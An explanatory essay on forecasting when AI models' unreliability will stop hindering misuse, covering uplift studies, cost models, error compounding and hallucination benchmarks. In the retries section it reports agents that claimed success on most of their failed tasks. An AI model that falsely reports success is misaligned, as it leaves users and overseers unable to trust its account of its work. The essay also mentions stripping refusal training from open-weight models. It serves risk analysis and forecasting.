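# When will AI stop being too unreliable to misuse? Trends and forecasts

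## What the barrier is and what a forecast of its end must say

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Language models state falsehoods with confidence, lose track of long tasks and produce plans that look sound but fail in practice. These errors annoy ordinary users and obstruct people who want to use a model for fraud, propaganda, computer break-ins or weapons. The accidental barrier is the unintended protection against misuse that comes from a model's own errors. Developers work to remove errors because their customers pay for correct answers, so the barrier weakens as the product improves.

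### How errors get in the way

The most familiar kind of error is hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with the model in March 2023, gives an early account of how hallucination affects misuse. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test the model. Those who asked it about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons often got answers that were too vague to use, impractical, or wrong in ways that "could sabotage or otherwise delay a threat actor". Longer answers contained more inaccuracies, and inaccurate answers often sounded convincing.

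The persuasiveness of wrong answers matters most. An untrained user cannot tell a convincing wrong answer from a right one, so they act on it, lose time, money or materials, and may never learn which step failed. A trained user can catch the mistake, but only by reading everything carefully, which uses up some of the time the model saved.

Protection doesn't necessarily fall in proportion to the error rate, though. OpenAI warned in the same document that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because people begin to trust a model that has given them correct answers. BetaNews' *The real risks of OpenAI's GPT-4* quotes a related passage, in which OpenAI predicted that users would challenge responses less as mistakes became harder to spot. OpenAI had honest users in mind, but the reasoning seems to apply also to a would-be attacker who doesn't know the field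 and has stopped checking the answers. One wrong instruction in an otherwise correct answer may be enough to stop that person. For novices, the barrier might therefore last longer than a falling error rate suggests.

Hallucination concerns single statements, while reliability is how consistently a system gives correct results across repeated runs, reworded requests and changed conditions. This differs from its best or average performance. A model that solves a problem in one run out of five can solve it, but it is of little use to someone who cannot tell which of the five answers is right. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, attributes the inconsistency to developers training these systems instead of writing rules as ordinary programmers do. As a result, developers cannot predict how a model will behave on new inputs, and many models answer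 the same prompt differently each time.

Two newer kinds of system, reasoning models and agents, change where errors appear. A reasoning model works through a long intermediate text before it answers, where it can correct a mistake or build on one. An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code runner. In the loop Rescorla describes, software around the model sends it the user's request and a list of tools, runs whichever tool the model's output names, returns the result, and repeats until the model produces a final answer. The user may see none of the intermediate steps, so a mistake that a person might notice in a chatbot's reply goes straight into the agent's next step.

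### What else stands in a misuser's way

Safeguards are the protections that developers put in place on purpose: training a model to refuse harmful requests, classifiers that screen requests and answers, account checks, and security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). The user sees a failure both when a safeguard makes the model refuse and when the model complies but gets the answer wrong, which is the accidental barrier at work. Anyone who counts the two together will misjudge how much protection remains once a safeguard breaks.

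Other obstacles lie outside the model. OpenAI observed in the GPT-4 document that a weapons programme needs more than information, and that export controls and licensing make the equipment hard to get. People seeking to misuse a model also need practical skill and money, and they risk arrest. Most of these obstacles would remain even if the model never hallucinated.

Safeguards and errors can also reinforce each other. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) models propagandists who use a commercial model while its provider monitors for abuse. The provider can detect abuse in any output, usable or not. If only a quarter of drafts are usable, a propagandist must request four drafts for each post, which makes the risk of detection per post four times what it would be with a perfect model. Better models therefore make monitoring a little less effective,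 even if the provider changes nothing.

A model's errors reduce its uplift, which is the gain in a person's chance of success from using the model, compared with using the internet or other tools alone. OpenAI researchers proposed a similar comparison in their 2019 discussion of GPT-2, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, which was to compare the time and expertise a task takes with and without a model. Low uplift does not prove that errors are the barrier to misuse, since even a flawless model adds little if a search engine already supplies the same answer.

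### Three meanings of "stops protecting"

A forecast that the barrier will stop protecting by a certain year could mean that a given kind of user will then succeed more often than some stated rate. That rate depends on the consequences of failure. A fraudster who sends thousands of messages can tolerate a success rate far below 1%, but someone whose failed attempt wastes scarce materials or attracts the police needs a much higher one.

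The same prediction could mean that nobody will need an expert to check the output, which is a strict requirement. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes a hypothetical disinformation bot whose output is reliable 99% of the time and incoherent the other 1%. A human still has to filter what it writes, which limits how far the operation can grow. Any literate person could do that filtering, but checking technical work takes a specialist. In late 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* still listed login credentials invented by the AI among the obstacles to fully autonomous attacks.

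Or the prediction could be about money: the expected cost of an attempt, with errors and checking included, falls below what the user can afford. Musser's model shows how such a calculation runs. Let w be a propagandist's hourly wage and L the number of posts that person writes in an hour, so that a handwritten post costs w/L. Let α be how many times faster the same person can review a model's draft than write a post, c the cost of generating one draft, and p the share of drafts that are usable. A usable post then costs (w/(αL) + c)/p, and the model pays for itself when

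(w/(αL) + c)/p < w/L.

Because c is tiny next to wages, this reduces to roughly α > 1/p. From press reports on Russian operations, Musser estimated w/L at about $0.44 on average, with c around one cent. At those prices, a reviewer who can check five drafts in the time it takes to write one post breaks even when a little over one draft in five is usable. Musser drew the uncertain quantities at random 10,000 times, with α between 2 and 10, and found an average break-even point of p = 0.25. At p = 0.75, the cost of producing content fell by about two thirds. The range for α is the weakest input, since it rests loosely on studies of programmers who accept or reject code suggestions.

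For propaganda posts, a steadily improving model crosses the cost threshold when about 25% of its output is usable, and a 50% success threshold when half is. Even at 99%, it has not reached the threshold at which nobody needs to check its output. Years could separate these dates if the last few per cent are hard to gain.

The order of these dates is not fixed either. Musser's comparison applies to an organisation that can already do the job by hand. A novice who wants technical help can't, and would have to pay a specialist to check the output, which risks exposure. An attempt is not worthwhile for the novice until the output no longer needs checking, so the cost date and the no-checking date are the same.

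### Which user, which misuse, which model

In January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which grades the uplift expected from AI over the following two years by type of attacker and by activity. The grades, from lowest to highest, are minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift.

| Activity | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms that sell to states, organised crime | Novice criminals, hackers-for-hire, hacktivists |
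|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Phishing and other deception | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Moving through a breached network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Copying out stolen data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

These grades are the judgements of analysts with access to classified intelligence, not measurements from a trial. Still, the novice column fits the idea that AI helps people most when they can check its output. The analysts expected novices to gain most from help with deceptive messages, which anyone can judge by reading them, and nothing from help with working inside an unfamiliar network, where novices could not tell good advice from bad. The NCSC itself attributed the uneven gains to expertise, data and resources, and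 did not mention model errors.

A skilled individual can check a model's work but has limited time. An organised group can spread the checking over several people and many targets, and it can tolerate failures. A state employs specialists, so errors set it back the least, although it also needed a model least. The NCSC expected capable criminal groups to sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay, and a novice who buys such a tool also benefits from the seller's checking. The barrier could therefore end for that novice well before any model becomes reliable in untrained hands.

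The kind of misuse matters because failures are easier to notice in some tasks than in others. A faulty program often crashes at once, while a mistake in laboratory work may show only much later. Some misuse can also succeed with poor output. Musser noted that a campaign meant only to distract, by flooding a platform with posts of any quality, might already have been possible with 2023 models and no human review.

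The choice of model also matters. Frontier models are the most capable at a given time, and their makers mostly keep them on company servers behind safeguards. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Rescorla points out that users can leave out the provider's filters and undo the model's refusal training, and that nobody can recall the model after its release. Rescorla wrote in July 2026 that the best Chinese open-weight models had historically trailed the leading closed ones by about six months to a year, though some recent measurements showed near parity on certain tasks. The accidental barrier should therefore last somewhat longer for open-weight models, but once it ends, only the obstacles outside the model will remain.

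Musser estimates that ideal monitoring of a commercial model could cost a propagandist up to roughly $3.5 million over ten million posts if the only alternative is writing by hand. If an open model 90% as good is available, that maximum falls below $250,000.

A usable forecast has to name the user, the misuse, the model and the meaning of "stops protecting", plus a rate or budget if that meaning requires one. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, comes close. It judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" before 2027, a term with a fixed probability range on the agency's scale, and expected that skilled people would have to stay in the loop. This is a forecast about checking for one kind of misuse. It doesn't specify which models it covers, and it doesn't address cost or rule out partly automated attacks, which the NCSC expected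 to grow. The agency also warned that technical surprise was likely.

### What people believed in 2023 and 2024

The argument that errors limit misuse predates ChatGPT. For *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI researchers monitored forums where people discuss misinformation, malware and fraud. After GPT-2 came out in 2019, they found discussion of misuse but few experiments and no successful deployments. They judged that the threat from low- and mid-skill actors was not immediate, "but significant improvements in reliability could change this". They expected AI researchers to eventually build models consistent enough to interest such actors.

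In March 2023 OpenAI applied similar reasoning to GPT-4. Besides the weapons findings, it said that hallucination and the limited amount of text the model could process at once significantly limited its use in cyber operations. It also expected hallucination to make the model less useful to propagandists where reliability mattered. These flaws were only partly reassuring, even then. GPT-4 had shortened some of the testers' weapons research by several hours without loss of accuracy, and OpenAI thought its information would be most useful to people without formal scientific training, who are the least able to catch its mistakes.

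Anthropic (2023), the developer of Claude, wrote the idea into policy that September. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), each requiring stronger protections than the last. A model moves up a level when it crosses a capability threshold, meaning a stated level of dangerous ability. The policy's example for ASL-2, the level of the models then on sale, was a system that can give bioweapon-related information a search engine would not find, but "too unreliably to be useful in practice". The announcement of the policy said a model could stay at ASL-2 either because it was not reliable enough, which is the accidental barrier, or because its information was no better than a search engine's. Anthropic thought Claude 2's information was mostly no better than a search engine's and only sometimes too unreliable, and it saw a real risk that the next generation of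 models would qualify for ASL-3.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biology experts and 50 students on the stages of making a biological threat. Half of each group used only the internet, and half also used GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, and neither gain was statistically significant. The gap between the groups looks like an effect of the accidental barrier, with experts able to sort good answers from bad where students could not. But only the experts used a version of GPT-4 that answered without refusing, so safeguards may account for some of the difference, and on two of the five tasks GPT-4 raised students to the experts' baseline.

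OpenAI described the result as "at most a mild uplift". A team at RAND, an American research organisation, had just concluded that language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought both conclusions might overstate the results, RAND's because its study tested only the ability to generate a plan. OpenAI conceded that a study of 100 participants could detect only very large effects and that its test did not cover physical work. Its participants were also taught how the model tends to fail, training that a lone novice would lack.

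Fortune (2025) reported that by June 2025 OpenAI executives had come to expect some successors of the company's o3 reasoning model to reach the high-risk level of its safety framework. They were most concerned about biological weapons and users with little or no scientific expertise.

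## How small error rates turn into failed attempts

A harmless example is moving a working program from one programming language to another in 100 steps, where each step translates a piece of code that later pieces depend on. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and a single mistake spoils the finished program, its chance of getting n steps right is pⁿ. The model would complete all 100 steps correctly about 37% of the time at 99% accuracy per step, and about 90% of the time at 99.9%.

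Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged the formula to find how many steps a task can have before the success rate falls to a chosen level s. The answer is ln(s)/ln(p), where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Steps done correctly | Success over 100 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
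| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |

Raising accuracy per step from 90% to 95% halves the errors, but someone who needs the whole program to work still fails more than 99 times in 100. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% turns a job that usually fails into one that usually works, even though the gain on a test of single steps is smaller.

Sinha and colleagues also directly measured how long a task models could complete. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and asked for a running total over a sequence of those words. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. With the whole sequence in one request, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode completed more than 2,100 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432. If errors were independent and these are the lengths at which success falls to 50%, the models were right on roughly 99.97% and 99.84% of steps. On those assumptions,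 a difference of about a tenth of a percentage point in accuracy per step let GPT-5 complete a task nearly five times longer.

### Self-repair and retries

The formula assumes that a model never fixes a mistake. If it fixes a share r of its errors before they do damage, an error rate of e per step effectively falls to e × (1 − r). For a model that errs on 1% of steps, repairing 80% of those errors cuts the effective error rate to 0.2% and raises success over 100 steps from 37% to about 82%. Repairing 90% would raise success to about 90%, the same gain as a tenfold cut in the original error rate. But a model may also introduce errors when it checks its work, by "fixing" steps that were already correct. In the 80% example, checking would have no net benefit if it spoiled about 0.8% of the correct steps.

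*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes an extreme case of correction at every step. The system solved a 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes just over a million moves, without an error. It asked a model for each move at least three times and chose by vote. Without correction, the model would have needed to make less than one error per million steps to have a 50% chance of finishing. The voting worked because the samples were rarely wrong on the same move, and because the puzzle, unlike most real projects, splits into small separate questions.

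A user can also run the whole job again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability P, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − P)^k, a measure researchers call pass@k. Three attempts at 37% give about 75%. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) contrasts this with pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is only 5% in this example. The 75% applies to a user who can recognise the good program among the three, perhaps by running the old program's tests on each. A user who picks one at random still has a 37% chance.

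Retrying each step works much better than retrying the whole job. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) gives the chance of completing all n steps as (1 − (1 − p)^m)ⁿ, where p is the chance that a single try at a step succeeds and m is the number of tries per step. At 99% accuracy, two tries per step give about a 99% chance of completing 100 steps, whereas two complete runs give about 60%. But this requires a dependable check after every step. Compilers and tests provide one for many programming mistakes, and few other kinds of work have an equivalent.

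Agents can also claim success when they have failed, so the user doesn't know to try again. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) covers agents that announce when they have finished. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, 75.8% of these agents' failures came with a claim of success. If the agent in the translation example falsely claims success at the same rate, and its user retries only when it reports failure, allowing three attempts raises success to about 43% instead of 75%.

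Repeated attempts at a task are rarely independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that any condition the runs share, such as the prompt or the difficulty of the task, can only lower the value of retries below what the formula for independent attempts gives. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analyzed repeated runs by 26 models on 228 software tasks from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. A model's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test on aircraft emergency procedures, only 30.6% of model-task pairs gave mixed results over three runs.

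Suppose a model always succeeds on 25% of jobs, succeeds half the time on another 24%, and never succeeds on the remaining 51%. Its average success rate is 37%, as before, but allowing three attempts at each job raises that only to 46%.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, found less agreement between runs. On one benchmark of general assistance and another of customer service, agents that could solve a task often failed it on some runs. How much a retry helps seems to depend on the kind of work.

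Comparing the work of two copies of a model doesn't help much, because they tend to fail on the same tasks. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents running the same model worked in sequence on 6,000 missions and failed on 39.4% and 37.2% of them. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. One agent may have passed its mistakes to the other, but agents that worked in parallel on models from different vendors also tended to fail together, with a weaker correlation.

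### The constant-hazard model

Steps are an awkward unit because people can divide the same task into ten steps or a thousand. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used time instead, working from METR's data on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Ord assumed that an agent runs the same risk of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains. This risk is called the hazard rate.

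With a constant hazard rate h, the chance of completing a task of t minutes is

S(t) = e^(−ht).

At the 50% time horizon, T₅₀, this chance is one half, so h = ln(2)/T₅₀. Putting that value back into the formula gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

T_p = T₅₀ × ln(p)/ln(0.5).

The 80% horizon is about 0.32 of the 50% horizon (0.223/0.693), and the 99% horizon is about 0.015 of it (0.01005/0.693). T₅₀ works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

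Ord also calculated how far the higher-reliability horizons lag behind the 50% horizon, using METR's finding that horizons doubled about every seven months. At that pace, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon reaches it about four years after. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, adds roughly two more years. A four-month doubling time would cut the four-year delay to about two. So for a user who can't check the output, the date when a model first succeeds at a task half the time is a poor guide to when it becomes useful.

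METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while a constant hazard predicts about three times. Ord gave up his constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a reanalysis of METR's data with a Weibull curve, S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k). Here λ sets the time scale, and the hazard falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, stays constant if k = 1 and rises if k is above 1. Every model had a k below 1, mostly near 0.6. The ratio of the horizon at success rate p to the 50% horizon then becomes (ln(p)/ln(0.5))^(1/k), which changes the predictions for a model with a one-hour 50% horizon.

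| Success rate required | Constant hazard | Weibull curve, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |

METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord concluded that horizons at 99% are "deeply uncertain", so the bottom row only shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of curve.

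The apparent fall in hazard may come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half of the tasks and three hours on the rest. It will complete 46% of one-hour tasks and 32% of two-hour tasks. If the hazard were constant and the same for all tasks, a 46% success rate at one hour would imply 21% at two hours. The hazard therefore seems to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within every task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a curve drawn across many tasks can't rule out a constant or even a rising hazard within each one, unless the curve itself indicates a rise.

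Zhao then used repeated runs to separate the two effects and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard in any model. For the five most capable models in METR's older data, the results pointed to a rising hazard. METR's newer data gave a weaker result that depended on how METR obtained the human times. The analysis also relies on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, for example that harder tasks are equally common at every length.

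### Correlated, harmless and hidden errors

Studies that follow single runs step by step have found that errors lead to more errors, at least in older models. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models on artificial tasks of up to 32 steps. The pⁿ pattern fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but in long runs accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. On a task that required following a hidden chain with a search tool, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time at eight steps and 13% at sixteen, where the formula would predict 76%. Sinha and colleagues found that the more wrong answers they planted in the conversation history, the less accurate later steps became. Larger models were no less prone to this, but reasoning models were largely unaffected.

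Errors that cluster by run instead make a long task more likely to succeed. Suppose 90% of runs are flawless and the other 10% get only 90% of steps right. Average accuracy is still 99% per step, but about 90% of runs now complete all 100 steps, compared with 37% if errors were independent. If a run fails, a fresh attempt is very likely to work. But if errors cluster by task, so that the model fails at certain tasks every time, trying those tasks again doesn't help. Two models with the same accuracy per step could therefore cause their users very different amounts of trouble.

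Agents recover from some of their errors, so *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, distinguishes an error (a faulty step) from a failure (the final outcome). *SecondChance* (2026) tests how long an error remains repairable. In 30 runs on a benchmark of software tool calls, 14 errors were still fixable when the run ended, while nine others were impossible to fix as soon as the agent made them. If 30% of all errors were like those nine, a model with 99% accuracy per step would succeed at only about 74% of 100-step tasks, even if it repaired every other error.

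Repair also depends on an error being visible. In the translation job, a piece of code that won't compile takes a few minutes to fix. A rounding rule the model copied incorrectly produces no warning, and every later piece that relies on it will be wrong too. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) measured the difference by tampering with the results tools return to agents. Agents flagged a problem in 91.3% of trials where the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% where it silently returned corrupted data. They also flagged a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so part of the 58.8% may reflect a general tendency to raise problems rather than detection of the corrupted data.

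Suppose half of the translation errors are hidden, and the agent notices errors at those two rates and repairs every one it notices. A 1% error rate per step then falls to an effective 0.25%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to about 78%. Hidden errors cause more than four fifths of the remaining failures, so handling visible errors better could add little.

Somebody may still catch a hidden error at the end. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, recorded silent failures in an assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and was protected by more than 4,000 automated tests. Roughly 70% of those failures were found because a person looked at the output. This is only one system, but the finding fits the earlier point about novices, since the person looking has to know what correct output looks like. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks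 and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but is unacceptable as a system that runs alone.

Some tasks can succeed even if some steps fail. If the 100 steps were separate pieces of writing and 95 good ones were enough, a model with 95% accuracy per step would succeed about 62% of the time, compared with 0.6% when every step has to be right. Musser's propagandist can tolerate some failures because one bad post doesn't spoil the others. Compounding errors protect best against misuse that involves long tasks in which each step depends on the one before.

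### How quickly protection can fall

If the hazard is constant, halving it raises the success rate to its square root. A model that completes a given task 0.01% of the time will complete it 1% of the time after one halving, then 10%, 32%, 56%, 75% and 87% after further halvings. Ord pointed out that a hazard that halves every seven months would produce METR's seven-month doubling of time horizons. At that rate, the success rate rises from 1% to 56% in 21 months, after years of almost no successes.

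Tests give little warning while success rates are very low. An evaluator who runs 50 attempts at a true success rate of 1% has about a 61% chance of seeing no successes. If the error rate then halves, the success rate rises to about 10%, and the chance of seeing none falls to about 0.5%. The evaluator would probably record a sudden jump, even though the error rate had been falling steadily.

How fast success rates rise depends on how the hazard changes during a task, which is unsettled. If doubling a model's time horizon has the same effect as halving the task, one doubling raises a 1% success rate to about 5% when k is 0.6, and to 10% when k is 1. Zhao's median estimate of k for the most capable models in METR's newer data was about 1.9, which would raise 1% to about 30%. That estimate is fragile, because none of these models showed a clear rise in hazard when Zhao used only tasks that METR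 had timed people doing. But it suggests that the average success rate over many tasks could climb slowly while any single task goes from almost impossible to fairly easy within a year or two. Forecasting one kind of misuse would then need more care than forecasting the average.

Small gains in self-repair have a large effect on these dates. Raising the repair rate from 80% to 90% halves the errors that survive, and so does raising it from 90% to 95%. If hazard otherwise halves every seven months, each of these gains brings the date forward by seven months. A model that goes from repairing none of its errors to repairing 80% of them reaches the same hazard about 16 months sooner, even if it makes as many mistakes as before. The benefit is smaller when some errors are irreversible. If 30% of errors can't be undone, even perfect repair of the others would bring the date forward by only about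 12 months.

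## Trends in factual errors, including the rise in some reasoning models

The formulas for long tasks take a model's error rate as given, but the rate of factual errors is hard to determine because a model can make fewer of them either by knowing more or by declining more questions. Published figures often don't separate these two effects. In 2025 some of these figures got worse from one generation of models to the next, and the press reported that newer models hallucinated more than older ones.

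### The results of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* compares them with o1, an earlier reasoning model, on two sets of questions. SimpleQA has about four thousand factual questions with short answers, and PersonQA asks for publicly available facts about people.

| Test and result | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
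|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA, hallucinated | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA, correct | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA, hallucinated | 44% | 51% | 79% |

On PersonQA, o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1, and o4-mini three times as often. OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less about the world. It partly attributed o3's result to the model's tendency to "make more claims overall", which led to more accurate claims and more false ones, but said it needed more research to understand the cause.

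The figures mostly fit this account. The two SimpleQA figures for o3 add up to 100%, so both seem to be shares of all questions. If PersonQA works the same way, o1 gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to 37% of its questions, compared with only 8% for o3. For every hundred questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. About 36% of the answers o3 gave were wrong, compared with 25% of o1's. Someone able to check the answers would have got more out of o3, but someone who couldn't would have come away with about twice as many falsehoods.

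Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, doubted that the PersonQA result deserved dozens of headlines, since OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of the test. The result also didn't show that reasoning caused the errors. According to Techzine, GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model without the reasoning step, had a hallucination rate of 19% on PersonQA, slightly higher than o1's. The other two reasoning models did much worse than GPT-4.5.

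### Why models guess

In September 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech published a general explanation, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). It begins with an example. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Part of the explanation concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns the patterns of a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues showed that pretraining would lead to errors even if the text contained none. Their argument compares writing a statement with judging one. Suppose a test mixes true statements from the training text with an equal number of plausible errors picked at random, and a program has to sort them. Any language model can do the sorting. It accepts a statement if its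 own probability of writing that statement is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and otherwise rejects it. They proved that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the chance that the model writes an error, err_iiv is the share of the mixed test that it sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total probability of those statements in the training text. It is small in a well-trained model.

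An example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose the model accepts 10% of the errors and rejects 20% of the true statements, weighted by how often they occur in the text. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than 10% of what the model writes. If δ is small, the model also puts about 20% of its probability on statements it rejects. True statements can account for little of that 20%, because each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/|E| and errors far outnumber truths, so nearly all of it falls on other errors. The model therefore writes errors about 30% of the time or more, twice the 15% of the mixed test that it sorts wrongly.

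Telling true statements from false ones is hardest when the facts follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from examples, but nothing else about a person predicts their birthday, and for each right date there are 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear once matters because statisticians use it to estimate how much a sample has missed.

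The bound has limits as a forecasting tool. It covers models straight after pretraining, before developers train them to be useful and to admit ignorance. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, so the proof does not show that errors are unavoidable in a finished product. *Innovation* (2026), which builds on a 2024 paper by Kalai and Vempala, points out that in the earlier framework a fact is whatever the source documents contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something Wikipedia lacks, even if it is true. The 2025 version sorts statements into valid ones and errors, but it assumes training text without errors, which does not exist in practice. The bound still suggests that errors should last longest on facts that few documents mention.

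Kalai and colleagues argued that hallucinations survive later training because of the way developers grade models. Most benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and zero by abstaining, so guessing is the better strategy. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though its grading guide might still rank an admission of ignorance below an answer with made-up content.

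Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target in each question and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. With a nine-point penalty, that threshold rises to 90%. They want this scoring in the main benchmarks, because another specialised hallucination test would do little to change what developers compete on.

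OpenAI's own models illustrate the problem. An IBM article about the paper describes a comparison of o4-mini and a small GPT-5 model on SimpleQA. By accuracy alone, o4-mini ranked higher, but it was wrong 75% of the time, while the GPT-5 model abstained more often and made fewer mistakes. The comparison also shows that OpenAI could cut a small model's error rate within months without teaching it more facts.

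The evidence for this part of the theory is arithmetic and a survey of grading rules. The researchers did not train similar models under both kinds of grading to see how much the guessing changed. Vempala, one of the co-authors, told IBM that penalising "I don't know" less during pretraining might have undesirable side effects, since nobody fully understands why pretraining works so well. Kate Soule, who directs product management for IBM's models, noted that a model that always declines to answer would also be useless.

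Teaching a model to abstain when it doesn't know an answer weakens the accidental barrier that unreliability poses to misuse, even if the model learns no new facts. A user who is told "I don't know" still lacks the fact but knows to look elsewhere, whereas a convincing wrong answer would mislead them.

### Separating wrong answers from missing ones

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched a test in November 2025 that scores knowledge and guessing separately. The original version of AA-Omniscience had 6,000 expert-level questions on business, law, health, the humanities, science and engineering, and software, which models answer without web search. Right answers raise the net score, which runs from −100 to 100, wrong answers lower it, and abstentions don't affect it. Guessing therefore improves the expected score only if the guess is more likely right than wrong.

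The test also produces a hallucination rate, and its definition is easy to misread. On its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Artificial Analysis defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers that weren't fully correct, a group that includes wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. It shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. The share of all questions that a model gets wrong is therefore

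wrong share = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate.

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, is the best-known case. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) reported that the model had the highest accuracy of any on the test, at 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. That rate covers only the 43% of questions the model didn't get right, so it answered about 37% of all questions wrong and gave partial answers or none to the other 6%. Artificial Analysis' net score for the model, 20, is the difference between 57 and 37.

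The Decoder gave hallucination rates of 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed their net scores as 26 and 33. Together, the hallucination rate and net score determine how many answers were right and wrong. Asterisks in the table mark the accuracy and hallucination figures calculated this way, and all figures in the last two columns are calculated.

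| Model and date of result | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as share of all questions | Wrong, as share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort), November 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Grok 4, November 2025 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | 46%* | 36% | 20% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, April 2026 | 55%* | 50% | 22% | 29% |
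| Claude Fable 5.1, November 2026 | 68% | 69%* | 22% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 | 59%* | 11% | 5% | 7% |

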